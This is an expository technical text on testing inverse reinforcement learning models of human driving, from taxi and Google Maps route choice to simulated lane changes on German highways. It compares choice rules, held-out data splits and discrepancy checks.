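Drivers' routes suit held-out testing better than Zurcher's bus engine replacements did. A GPS logger in a car records the driver's choice at every junction, and a few weeks of driving yield enough trips to set some aside for testing. Researchers have used such records to compare reward models that differ in their features or in the rule that turns rewards into choice probabilities.

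### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They cut the traces into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. They fitted their models to a fifth of the remaining trips and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

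The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features: the miles a route covers on each class of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind. The same weights applied to all drivers and destinations. Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end points.

The simplest prediction was the fastest route at typical speeds, with nothing fitted to the drivers. Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for weights that make the observed routes beat all others by a margin, and gives no probabilities. The remaining models use softmax in one of two ways. Path-level softmax, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed, chooses among whole routes, where $R$ is a route's total reward:

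$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{\exp\{R(\text{route})\}}{\sum_{\text{routes}}\exp\{R(\text{route}')\}}$$

Action-level softmax models the driver as making a new choice at every junction. It values each road by the best route that begins with it, which is the "hard" version of long-run value.

| Prediction | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log probability per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
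| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level softmax, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level weights, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Path-level softmax | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The gap of 1.06 nats between −6.85 and −7.91 means that path-level softmax gives the driver's actual route nearly three times the probability on a typical trip ($e^{1.06} \approx 2.9$). Both probabilities are small, about 1 in 940 and 1 in 2,700, because a trip involves many turns.

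One reason to be careful with this gap is that Ziebart and colleagues describe the log probabilities as covering training trips in their text, but withheld trips in their table caption. The inconsistency probably matters little, because fitting 22 weights to about 1,850 trips leaves little room for overfitting.

A more serious concern is that the two models may spread their probability over different routes. To save computing time, Ziebart and colleagues fitted path-level softmax within a limited class of reasonably good routes. Action-level softmax gives some probability to every route, including ones that loop around the block. If each model's score reflects its own set of routes, path-level softmax gained an advantage from leaving out routes that no taxi driver would take, regardless of its choice rule. Ziebart and colleagues don't give the size of the class, but the one used for this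 score can't have been tiny, since guessing evenly among five routes would score −1.61.

The route-matching columns mostly avoid this problem, and they rank the models in the same order with a smaller gap. The last two rows are the most informative comparison. Each model predicts the route that scores best under its weights, so the two differ only in those weights, which were fitted assuming different choice rules. The path-level weights matched 2.2 percentage points more trips, or about 165 of the 7,403. Replacing travel time with fitted features gained 7 to 10 points with either softmax rule.

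### Two ways to divide probability among three routes

The two rules can give different probabilities even when all routes are equally good. Suppose three routes with the same reward lead from A to B. At the first junction, one route goes left and the other two go right, splitting only near B. Path-level softmax gives each route a probability of 1/3. Action-level softmax gives 1/2 to each direction, so the left route gets 1/2 and the two right routes get 1/4 each.

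Action-level softmax compares a route only with the routes that branch off at the same junction. Routes with equal rewards can then have different probabilities, and the best route may not be the most likely one. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw, which computer scientists call label bias.

Transport researchers object instead to the first answer, which assigns 1/3 to each route. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) illustrates the problem with almost the same three routes. The two right-hand routes are nearly the same road, so one would expect half the drivers to go left and half to go right.

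This is again the difference between hard and soft values. Soft values give the right-hand junction extra value for its two onward roads, so 2/3 of the drivers turn right and each route gets 1/3 of them. The recursive logit, a transport model that Mai and colleagues build on, assumes drivers choose one road at a time using soft values and the same temperature everywhere. It is equivalent to a path-level softmax over every possible route.

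Mai and colleagues' own model, the nested recursive logit, lets the temperature differ from road to road. If the temperature is 1 at the first junction and $\mu$ at the second, then

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+2^{\mu}}$$

This gives 1/3 when $\mu$ is 1, 0.41 when $\mu$ is 0.5, and approaches 1/2 as $\mu$ falls to zero. A low $\mu$ means drivers have few private reasons for preferring one of the two similar routes over the other. The modeler can estimate $\mu$ from the data instead of choosing between 1/3 and 1/2 in advance.

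But neither action-level softmax nor the nested model measures overlap directly. On the return trip from B to A, all three routes separate at the first junction, and both models give each a probability of 1/3, even though the routes overlap as much as on the trip out.

### Do people treat similar routes as one option?

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with an online study. Participants chose a route around an obstacle on a small grid. A control group of 40 saw a route to the left and its mirror image to the right, plus a bad route that caught inattentive participants. Another group of 37 saw the same three routes and two more on the right, similar to the one already there.

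In the control group, 47.5% went left. If people followed path-level softmax with the same preferences, the extra routes should have cut this share to 23%. Bobu and colleagues' LESS rule divides each route's softmax weight by the density of similar routes around it. In this study it counts the three right-hand routes as one, so it predicts the share will stay at 47.5%. With the extra routes, 41% went left.

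A chi-squared test rejected the softmax prediction ($X^2 = 6.27$) but not the LESS prediction ($X^2 = 0.72$). However, the test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, though it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the softmax prediction is off by about 1.8 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The study therefore favors LESS but doesn't rule out path-level softmax. Unlike most route studies, it tested each rule on people whose choices were not used to set the prediction.

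The choice rule also affects the inferred reward. Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrators with known rewards, half following softmax and half following LESS. For both groups, inference recovered the true reward more often when it assumed the rule the demonstrators had followed. Under softmax, a demonstrated route that resembles many others is weak evidence about the reward, because the similar routes split the probability among them. A route with few similar alternatives is stronger evidence and can dominate the inference, even if the demonstrator chose it by chance.

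### Borlänge: four models on the same trips

Mai and colleagues compared corrections for overlapping routes using 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, a Swedish town with little congestion and 7,459 road links (stretches of road between junctions). The reward in all four models includes travel time, left turns, U-turns and a fixed penalty for every link. Two of the models add an overlap feature called link size, an estimate of the share of traffic a link would carry, which is high where many good routes share the link. Two let the temperature vary with each link's travel time, link size and number of outgoing roads.

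Mai and colleagues fitted the models to a random 80% of the trips and scored them on the other 20%, and repeated this 40 times. The loss is the negative log probability per trip, so lower is better.

| | One temperature | Varying temperature | One temperature, overlap feature | Varying temperature, overlap feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −2.494 | −1.854 | −3.060 | −2.139 |
| Left turn | −0.933 | −0.679 | −1.057 | −0.748 |
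| Each link | −0.411 | −0.258 | −0.353 | −0.224 |
| U-turn | −4.459 | −3.340 | −4.531 | −3.301 |
| Overlap | – | – | −0.227 | −0.155 |
| Log-likelihood, all trips | −6303.9 | −6187.9 | −6045.6 | −5952.0 |
| Held-out loss per trip | 3.392 | 3.336 | 3.252 | 3.204 |

The overlap feature alone lowers the held-out loss by 0.140 nats, and varying temperatures alone lower it by 0.056. Together they lower it by 0.188, which raises the probability of a typical trip by about 21%. A trip has about 20 links, so the gain per link is under 0.01 nats. The gain is still reliable, because the differences between models hardly changed across splits.

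Holding out trips made almost no difference to the comparison. The richest model outperformed the simplest by 0.192 nats per trip on the full sample and by 0.188 on held-out trips. With at most eight parameters and 1,832 trips, the models overfit little.

Mai and colleagues warn that the overlap feature, link size, and the varying temperatures draw on the same variation in the data. In their richest model, link size is part of both the reward, where it makes drivers avoid links that many good routes share, and the temperature, where it makes choices more consistent on those links. Both effects change how the model divides drivers among overlapping routes, so the data from some towns might not be enough to tell them apart.

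Mai and colleagues report no such problem in Borlänge, and their results support this. The gains from using each correction alone add up to 0.196, close to the gain of 0.188 from using both, so the corrections mostly improve different predictions. The overlap weight is also about 7% of the travel-time weight in both models that include it.

It is less clear that the overlap weight belongs in the reward. A negative weight could mean that drivers dislike busy roads, or only that softmax overestimates how often they choose overlapping routes. Both interpretations fit the trips equally well, but only the first would help a town planner understand what drivers want.

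The choice rule also affects forecasts. Under path-level softmax with fixed features, closing a road raises the probability of every remaining route by the same proportion. When Mai and colleagues closed a link on the most popular route in an invented network, the nested model's probabilities rose by 151% for routes that shared a road with that route and by 93% for the others. Held-out trips on an unchanged network test such forecasts only indirectly.

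### What a better choice rule did to the reward

Because the temperatures differ across the Borlänge models, only the ratios between weights are comparable. The penalty for a left turn, measured in units of travel time, is very stable across the four models, at 0.37, 0.37, 0.35 and 0.35. The penalty for each link falls from 0.16 units in the simplest model to 0.10 in the richest.

*Recursive Network MEV Model for Route Choice Analysis* (Mai, 2015) extends this work using the same trips. Its model allows correlation between a driver's private reasons for choosing each road out of a junction, as there would be if two of the roads led the same way. On 20 new random splits, the held-out loss was 3.17 without the overlap feature and 3.07 with it, compared with 3.34 and 3.21 for the nested model.

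In Mai's model the penalty for a left turn is still between 0.36 and 0.38 units of travel time, but the penalty for each link is now less than 0.05, under a third of its value in the simplest model. One likely reason is that the simplest model also needed the link penalty to keep long, winding routes from getting too much probability. It treats each route's appeal as independent, and the number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of links. If that is the reason, much of the drivers' apparent dislike of junctions came from the choice rule.

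A study of Danish drivers shows a similar shift. In *Identification of local detouredness and correlation effects*, Duncan, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) wanted to correct another odd feature of softmax, that it gives even absurd routes some probability. The reward in their models depends on minutes of travel and kilometers driven. Some of the models give zero probability to any route whose weighted total of time and distance is more than a certain multiple of the lowest total. They fitted these models to 7,993 GPS-tracked trips in eastern Denmark, with up to 100 computer-generated alternatives for each trip. The ratio of the time weight to the distance weight is the number of extra kilometers a driver would accept to save a minute.

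| Model | Log-likelihood | Kilometers per minute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −21,443 | 1.7 |
| Softmax with cost bound | −21,437 | 1.7 |
| Softmax with overlap correction | −18,547 | 3.3 |
| Overlap correction and cost bound | −18,540 | 3.3 |
| Overlap correction, cost bound and local detours | −17,862 | 3.3 |

The overlap correction improves the fit far more than anything else, and it nearly doubles the inferred value of time relative to distance. The plain softmax model could therefore wrongly predict whether drivers would accept a longer but faster bypass.

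The cost bound improves the log-likelihood by only 6 or 7 nats, less than 0.001 per trip. Its estimated value, about 1.6 times the cost of the lowest-cost route in the fullest model, also depends heavily on how Duncan and colleagues cleaned the data. The model gives any trip beyond the bound probability zero, so the estimate has to lie above the highest relative cost in the sample. Duncan and colleagues had already removed the ten trips with the highest relative costs, suspecting GPS errors or lost drivers, and another 102 with unrealistic detours. These removals may well have been justified, but different ones would have changed the bound. For the same reason, one unusual trip in a held-out sample could rule out the model.

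The last model in the table also includes a feature for local detours, which measures how far a route strays from the best path on its worst stretch. Adding this feature improved the fit by 678 nats. Duncan and colleagues had expected drivers to reject any route whose local detour passed some threshold, but the estimated threshold rose to 30, the highest value they allowed, which is effectively no threshold. Drivers seem to dislike local detours but not rule them out.

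The fullest Danish model scores −2.23 nats per trip, compared with −3.20 for the nested model with the overlap feature in Borlänge and −6.85 in Pittsburgh. These scores don't show that Danish drivers are the most predictable, because the Danish model spreads probability over at most 100 routes, the Borlänge model spreads it over every possible route, and the trips differ in length.

### Is a reward better than counting past turns?

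*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a second paper on the same taxi data, compared its reward model with Markov models, which have no reward function. A Markov model predicts the next turn by counting what drivers previously did at the same junction in similar circumstances. One version judged similarity by the last few roads traveled, and another by the area the driver was heading to.

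This time Ziebart and colleagues fitted the models to 80% of the trips, pooled across all 25 drivers, and predicted 55,725 turns on the remaining trips. They counted only junctions where the driver had a real choice. Earlier evaluations of Markov models had included places with only one way to go, which made up 28% of decisions in one case and 95% in another. When 95% of decisions are forced, a model that gets half of the real choices right is still 97.5% accurate overall.

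| Model | Correct turns | Log probability per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | −0.781 |
| Best Markov model using recent roads | 86.2% | −0.319 |
| Best Markov model using destination | 85.8% | −0.319 |
| Reward model | 91.0% | −0.240 |
| Reward model with time of day and traffic | 93.2% | −0.201 |

The reward model is clearly more accurate than the Markov model, mainly because it can use the destination. A Markov model needs separate counts for each destination, which soon leaves too little data for each one. When Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into four million destination cells, the Markov model's accuracy fell to 59.3%. Its most accurate version treated the whole map as one cell, so it ignored the destination. In a reward model, a new destination changes only where the route must end, and the reward for each road stays the same.

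So the models did not use the same information equally, and a stronger direct behavior model might have narrowed the gap. The reward model was also more flexible than the one in the first paper. Besides the shared features, it had a separate cost for each of more than 300,000 road segments, with a penalty on large costs. Like the Markov counts, these costs can record which roads the drivers favor without explaining why.

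Predicting whole routes helps separate planning from preference. The Markov model matched at least 90% of the route on about 30% of trips. Predicting the fastest route, without learning anything from the drivers, did so on 44.0% of trips, and the reward model did so on 61.0%. A good part of the reward model's advantage over the Markov model therefore comes from assuming that drivers head efficiently toward a destination, and the learned costs add another 17 points. The first paper's reward model reached 53%. The second paper's model had road-specific costs, traffic reports and four times as much training data, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

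Ziebart and colleagues also used the model to predict a driver's destination, based on which destinations would make the route so far sensible. After 10% of the trip, its prediction was off by 6.7 km, compared with 7.7 km for a method that assumes drivers take efficient routes. After 80% of the trip, both were off by about 4 km.

### Google Maps: many more roads and trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest study of this kind, covering about 200 million road segments and 110 million training trips. Google's researchers compared several rewards and choice rules in nine metropolitan areas. Their own choice rule uses path-level softmax for a limited number of steps, then assumes the driver takes the highest-reward route. It becomes path-level softmax with no limit and action-level softmax with a limit of one step.

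The table gives the percentage of held-out car trips that each model's best route matched exactly, with the loss in brackets.

| Reward | Action-level | Path-level | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | 45.2% (3.93) | 45.2% (4.44) | 45.5% (3.93) |
| Neural network | 46.2% (3.62) | 45.4% (3.73) | 46.3% (3.59) |
| Separate weight for every road | 49.0% (26.84) | 49.2% (26.75) | 49.3% (26.75) |
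| Neural network and road weights | 49.9% (2.97) | 50.1% (2.89) | 50.3% (2.88) |

Changing the choice rule moves the match rate by less than one percentage point, while changing the reward moves it by up to five. Neither of the older rules is consistently better. With the largest reward, path-level softmax matches more car trips, but action-level softmax matches more trips by mopeds and other two-wheelers (55.5% versus 54.9%).

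The evidence for the mixture is weak. With the largest reward, it beat the next-best rule by 0.23 points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers, but the p-values were 0.051 and 0.122, even with 360,000 test trips. The researchers also tried several step limits and mention only training and validation trips. If they chose the limit using the same validation trips, this small advantage is somewhat exaggerated.

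The reward with a separate weight for every road matches more trips than the neural network, yet its loss is about seven times as large. The most likely explanation is overconfidence, which the log score penalizes and the match rate does not. The match rate is more relevant for Google's purpose, because the app recommends the route with the highest reward and does not use the probabilities. But a loss of 27 nats is a serious reason to doubt inferences from this reward about how much drivers care about each feature.

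The headline result in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) is a 16–24% improvement in route match rate over a hand-tuned baseline. Route match rate is the percentage of trips that exactly match the suggested route. It rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for cars worldwide, about 7 percentage points, and from 44.8% to 55.6% for two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in some regions. Exact matching is strict because a trip that differs by one side street counts as a failure. On a measure of how much the driven and suggested routes overlap, the worldwide figure for cars rose from 69.1% to 72.1%.

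A higher match rate doesn't show that the new routes are faster or that drivers are happier with them. The trips also come from people who were navigating with Google Maps. Many of them were presumably following its suggestions, so the model may have partly learned Google's earlier advice. This could have inflated the reported improvement, but it could just as easily have reduced it if drivers were following routes very like the baseline's.

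Some of the learned rewards clearly don't reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is almost never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the fitted model gave it a large positive reward. The reward compensated for the map's mistake, which is helpful for recommending routes but misleading as a description of what people want.

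### Which data to hold out

These studies mostly held out random trips, but modelers can also hold out single decisions, dates, drivers, destinations or regions. The table shows what each option leaves in the fitting data and what claim it can support.

| Held out | What the fitting data still contain | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | The rest of the same trip | Filling gaps in recorded trips |
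| Trips | The same drivers, roads and many of the same destinations | Predicting similar trips by these drivers |
| Later dates | Earlier trips by the same regular drivers | Predicting the near future |
| Drivers | The same roads and destinations | Predicting new drivers in the same area |
| Destinations | The same drivers, and roads nearby | Applying the reward to new goals |
| Regions | Other places with similar kinds of road | Applying the reward elsewhere |

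Holding out single decisions is the weakest test. If we know which roads a driver took before and after a junction, we usually know what she did at the junction. Even a model that doesn't use the later roads has been fitted to other choices on the same trip, which share influences such as hurry, a passenger or a road closure. The 37,000 link choices in Borlänge also aren't independent tests, because they come from 1,832 trips. The taxi study held out whole trips and scored the individual turns on them, so its models weren't fitted to other choices from the trips they were tested on.

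Holding out trips at random is reasonable when the reward has only a few weights. In Borlänge, the 1,832 trips went to 466 destinations, about four trips to each, so most held-out trips ended somewhere that also appeared in the fitting data. This overlap hardly matters for a reward with five weights, which are too few to fit individual destinations. It matters much more for a reward with a separate weight for every road, which can score well on a held-out trip because trips in the fitting data used the same streets.

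Neither taxi paper held out drivers. All 25 contributed trips to both the training and the test data, so the results measure how well one shared reward predicts more trips by the same drivers. New drivers might be harder to predict. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students how they would drive between two familiar places, the most popular of seven routes never got more than eight votes. A test on new drivers would also have a much smaller effective sample, of 25 drivers instead of thousands of trips.

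Google's researchers split two weeks of trips by date into training and test sets. This keeps the model from training on trips made after those it is tested on, but a commuter who takes the same route every morning can appear in both sets.

The main reason to infer a reward is that the same preferences should apply when the goal changes, and holding out destinations comes closest to testing this. Taxi drivers go to so many different places that a random split of their trips already holds out some destinations, and the Markov model's trouble with exact destinations shows how hard this test is. A stricter test would remove every trip to a whole district from the fitting data.

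Predicting trips in held-out regions is harder still. Google's researchers fitted rewards in one metropolitan area and tested them in the others, where the rewards were less accurate. They concluded that preferences differ from place to place. That may be true, but local map errors like the one in Nottingham, or local conditions that the features don't measure, would produce the same result. The reward with a separate weight for every road can't be tested this way, because its weights belong to particular streets.

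## Highway driving: checking simulated behavior against real behavior

A model of highway driving has to predict a driver's moment-to-moment behavior, such as when she changes lanes, how close she gets to the car ahead, and how hard she brakes. Engineers want these predictions because self-driving cars have to anticipate how the people around them will respond. A good held-out score is not enough, because a model can predict each fraction of a second well and still crash within a few seconds when it controls a simulated car. Researchers therefore also let the fitted model drive in simulation and compare its driving with real driving.

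### A test on German highways

*A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022) tests a driver model that Sadigh and colleagues had built into one of the first controllers designed to interact with human drivers. Nobody had previously compared the model with natural driving. Its reward has four features: the squared difference from the driver's desired speed, and closeness to the center of a lane, the edge of the road, and other vehicles. The simulated driver plans 0.2 seconds (five video frames) ahead.

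The data came from drones filming six stretches of German highway, so the drivers did not know they were being recorded. Each vehicle stayed in view for 14 seconds on average. Siebinga and colleagues automatically extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward has no feature for this rule.

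Siebinga and colleagues then fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change and started a simulated driver with those weights from the real driver's initial position. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, and the simulated driver knew those paths in advance. They call this a best-case scenario because the model had to reproduce only the situation it was fitted to.

The tactical test asked whether the simulated driver made the right maneuver. Every real driver in the sample had changed lanes without crashing.

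| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

These figures cover only the 3,279 lane changes for which the fitting found weights. It found none for the other 2,302. If we count those as failures too, the model reproduced 24% of all the lane changes.

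The sample contains only situations in which people changed lanes, so a model that always moved left without hitting anything would score 100%. A fuller test would include drivers who came up behind a slower vehicle and stayed there, to see how often the model changes lanes when people don't.

The operational test checked whether the simulated drivers who changed lanes did so the way people do. It used two measures from research on human driving. The time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed. The time to collision is the same distance divided by the difference between the two vehicles' speeds, which gives the time left before a crash if neither driver reacts. This becomes infinite when the speeds are equal, so Siebinga and colleagues used its inverse, where a higher number means more danger.

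As they crossed into the next lane, real drivers had an average time gap of 1.05 seconds, and simulated drivers had one of 0.85 seconds. At the average speed of about 30 meters per second, these gaps are about 31 and 25 meters. The average inverse time to collision was 0.19 per second for real drivers and 0.47 for simulated ones. With the vehicle ahead 30 meters away, these averages correspond to closing speeds of about 6 and 14 meters per second. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance. However, the reported effect size implies that inverse time to collision varied widely, with a standard deviation of around 0.9 per second, so a minority of very close approaches probably accounts for much of the difference in that measure.

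The simulated drivers who stayed in their lane tailgated, while people following another car drift back and forth around a preferred distance. This comparison is weaker than the other two. Siebinga and colleagues had no human car-following in their sample, so they used 55 examples from elsewhere in the recordings, and those drivers may not have wanted to overtake.

### Why the simulated drivers crashed

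Siebinga and colleagues watched some of the simulated drives and traced many of the collisions to the feature for closeness to other vehicles, which puts a penalty around each vehicle that depends only on distance. Real drivers also consider relative speed. When overtaking, they will willingly move in close behind a car in the left lane if it is traveling at the same speed as them or faster.

Under this reward, the lane change moves the driver from a low penalty to a high one. The fit can make this probable only by giving the penalty a small weight. A simulated driver with this weight does not copy the lane change, because the penalty is still slightly lower in the right-hand lane. It stays there until it hits the slower vehicle ahead, since the small weight also reduces the penalty for a collision. Fitting the weights therefore made a flawed reward worse. Taken literally, they describe a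 driver who hardly minds crashing, but the recorded driver changed lanes to avoid a slower vehicle.

The failed fits have a different cause. The likelihood compares the recorded driving with everything else the driver could have done, which requires an integral over all possible movements. Siebinga and colleagues' procedure approximates the reward near the recorded driving with a dome-shaped function, for which the integral has a simple formula. The formula breaks down if the reward curves upward. In 97% of the failed fits, the search was pushing strongly toward rewarding drivers for departing from their desired speed, which makes the reward curve upward. The modelers had set each driver's desired speed to the highest speed in the clip, and they suspect that such features don't suit real traffic. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to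 Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoids this approximation by replacing the integral with a sum over sampled trajectories that a real car could follow.

The mismatches with real behavior can't all be attributed to the reward, because the simulation also tested other assumptions, including a planning horizon of 0.2 seconds. Siebinga and colleagues limited sideways acceleration to 1.63 meters per second squared, the largest value in the data. Under that limit, a car moving straight ahead can shift only about 3 centimeters sideways within the horizon, while the benefit of overtaking a truck comes several seconds later. They left longer horizons to future work.

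The simulated drivers always took the action with the highest reward, although the fitting assumed softmax choice. Suppose the fitted model gives changing lanes a probability of 45% in some situation and staying in the lane 55%. Sampling from the model would produce a lane change 45% of the time, but a driver that maximizes reward would never change lanes in that situation. The probability that the fitted softmax model assigns to the correct maneuver could therefore be higher or lower than the 40.2%.

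The model of the car also differed between fitting and simulation. The reward models were fitted as if drivers controlled their speed directly, while the simulated drivers controlled acceleration. They could accelerate at 20 meters per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, because that value appeared in the data. Siebinga and colleagues expect more demonstrations per driver to help only slightly, because they think the features are at fault. Their account of the collisions makes this plausible, but separating the causes would require changing one assumption at a time.

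### Different situations, different weights

In 2020, Naumann, Sun and colleagues compared cost functions directly in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior*. They reviewed the features that earlier models used, including speed, acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), position in the lane and distance to other traffic. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to fit weights to recorded driving in three situations: staying in a lane, turning right and stopping.

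No single set of weights was best. Drivers' acceleration mattered more than their jerk in all three situations, but otherwise the important features and their weights differed greatly, even though none of the situations involved interaction with other cars. Siebinga and colleagues cite these differences as a reason to validate every new set of features as a new model.

One fitted weight shows why the differences need not reflect differences in what people want. In right turns, the weight on staying near the center of the lane was very large, but Naumann and colleagues doubted that drivers care more about the center when turning. Turning requires sideways acceleration, which the model penalizes, so a driver who cared only about comfort would go straight. The model has no feature for wanting to go right, so the lane-center weight has to offset that penalty. The penalty for each road link in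 Borlänge may have similarly compensated for a missing part of the model.

Naumann and colleagues also point out that it matters where a recording ends, because braking for a stop sign looks pointless if the clip stops before the sign. They therefore recommend segments that end in a state that would satisfy the driver regardless of her reward weights, such as cruising at the desired speed in the middle of a lane. A lane change cut into 0.2-second pieces does not meet this condition.

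Adding a feature can improve a reward model, and held-out driving data can test whether it does. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) tested whether drivers care about the inconvenience they cause to others. It fitted cost functions with and without a courtesy feature to 100 lane changes from a Californian interstate and kept another 53 for testing. The version with courtesy reproduced human driving more accurately, but the evidence comes from only 53 test examples on a single road. The result also doesn't show whether drivers are courteous or merely cautious, because leaving room for the car behind also protects the driver in front.

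### Why feature totals are a weak test

A natural first check is to compare feature totals, such as how much the simulated and real drivers accelerate and how far they stray from the lane center. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) plots the difference in features between model and driver during training, along with the log-likelihood and a measure of how close the predicted path is to the human one. For path-level softmax (the maximum-entropy model), the feature-difference curve mostly shows that the fitting worked, because fitting makes the totals match, as it does in Rust's bus-engine model.

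The gradient of the likelihood shows why. Let $F_i(\tau)$ be the total of feature $i$ over a trajectory $\tau$, for example the sum of squared accelerations. The model's log probability for a demonstration is

$$\log P(\tau) = \sum_i \theta_i F_i(\tau) - \log Z(\theta), \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp\Big\{\sum_i \theta_i F_i(\tau')\Big\}$$

Changing the weight $\theta_i$ affects the first term in proportion to $F_i(\tau)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is an average of $F_i$ over all trajectories, weighted by their probabilities under the model. So

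$$\frac{\partial \log P(\tau)}{\partial \theta_i} = F_i(\tau) - \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,F_i(\tau')$$

Fitting stops when the observed feature totals, averaged over all demonstrations, equal the model's expected totals, so they match whether or not the reward is right.

Siebinga and colleagues' speed feature gives a simple example. Suppose it is a model's only feature, and a driver spends half the clip at her top speed and half at 2 meters per second below it. The average squared difference from her top speed is 2. With a reward of $\theta(v - v_{\text{top}})^2$, softmax choice gives a normal distribution of speeds centered on $v_{\text{top}}$, and the fit sets its variance to 2 by choosing $\theta = -1/4$. The feature total matches exactly, but the simulated driver exceeds the top speed half the time, which the real driver by definition never did. Plotting the two sets of speeds would make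 the mismatch obvious.

The match is exact only if the modeler simulates from the same softmax model, in the same situations, with no approximation in the fitting and no penalty on large weights. A mismatch is still worth knowing about, but it usually means that one of these conditions failed rather than that the reward is wrong. Siebinga and colleagues approximated the likelihood and simulated drivers that maximize the reward, so the simulated drivers could differ from the real ones even on features in the reward.

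### Choosing what to compare

A good discrepancy statistic should measure something the fit did not target, and its value should differ if the model is wrong in a way that matters. The time gap at the moment of a lane change meets both conditions. No reward feature refers to it, and a controller that predicts other drivers will cut in at 25 meters will behave differently from one that predicts 31 meters.

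General measures of error often miss such faults. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a predicted path can pass through a car in the next lane and still look good, because its average distance from the real path is small. They therefore sort simulated drives by maneuver first and compare gaps and timing only within each maneuver, since averaging the time gaps of overtaking and following drivers would describe neither group.

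The tactical test counts a lane change as correct whether it happens two seconds into the clip or ten, but a driver who pulls out at the last moment is much harder to share a road with. Timing is therefore worth checking separately, by comparing the distributions of when simulated and real lane changes start, or of how long they take.

Another useful statistic is the dependence between successive actions. Two drivers may both brake in 10% of frames, one in a single smooth stretch and the other in scattered taps. A model that adds fresh softmax noise 25 times a second will tend to produce the taps. The correlation between acceleration in one frame and the next would reveal this, as would the number of switches between speeding up and slowing down. Rust checked for the same kind of fault when he tested whether Zurcher's last decision helped to predict his next one.

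Models that fit one reward to all drivers tend to understate how much drivers differ. Suppose each driver's time gaps vary from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and we record ten gaps per driver. If all drivers were alike, their personal averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.13 seconds ($0.4/\sqrt{10}$). A standard deviation of 0.3 seconds would show that some people habitually drive closer than others, and a model could miss this even if it matched the overall average. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) address this problem by fitting a distribution of cost functions instead of one in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*. They report that the distribution expresses the diversity of real driving better, and that the driving styles it extracts match how people in a user study interpreted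 them.

The German recordings can't support the calculation with ten gaps because they show each vehicle only once, for a few seconds. Fitting separate weights to every lane change, as Siebinga and colleagues did, allows for differences between drivers but mixes them with differences between situations and with estimation error. One alternative is to find many drivers in nearly the same situation. A chapter of Siebinga's doctoral dissertation (2024) covers how to do this automatically by searching large sets of natural driving data for similar traffic scenes.

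### One step at a time, or a whole drive

A modeler can test predictions in two ways. In one-step prediction, the model is given the driver's real actions up to some moment and predicts only the next one. The next prediction starts from the real situation that followed, so mistakes don't accumulate. In a free-running simulation, the model starts from a real situation, and its own actions then shape the situations that follow.

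Held-out likelihood tests a model one step at a time, even when the modeler reports it for whole trajectories, because each action's probability is conditional on what the person had actually done up to then. The score therefore doesn't directly measure how the model would behave in situations it would reach only through its own mistakes.

For example, suppose a driver's position in her lane is disturbed at random by about 1 centimeter per frame, and she corrects 2% of any deviation from the center per frame. She will typically stay within about 5 centimeters of her usual line. A model with the same disturbances but no corrections makes one-step predictions that differ from the correct model's by about a millimeter, and its log score is worse by 0.005 nats per frame. In free-running simulation, however, its typical deviation grows to 10 centimeters after 4 seconds and 22 centimeters after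 20 seconds, and keeps growing. With thousands of frames, a held-out score would reliably detect the difference, but few people would guess from a loss of 0.005 nats that the simulated car eventually leaves its lane.

Errors that all go in the same direction are worse. A bias of 1 centimeter per frame adds up to a meter in 4 seconds, which is enough for the side of a 2-meter-wide car that starts in the center of a 4-meter lane to reach the edge of the lane.

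Wen (2023) describes how such errors compound in direct behavior models. Small mistakes lead the simulated driver into situations that are rare in the training data, where the model's predictions are even worse. A reward model is partly protected from this because it can still yield sensible actions in unfamiliar situations, provided that the reward is sensible there too. In the German study, the penalty for closeness was not sensible in such situations, and the simulated drivers kept going toward the vehicle ahead.

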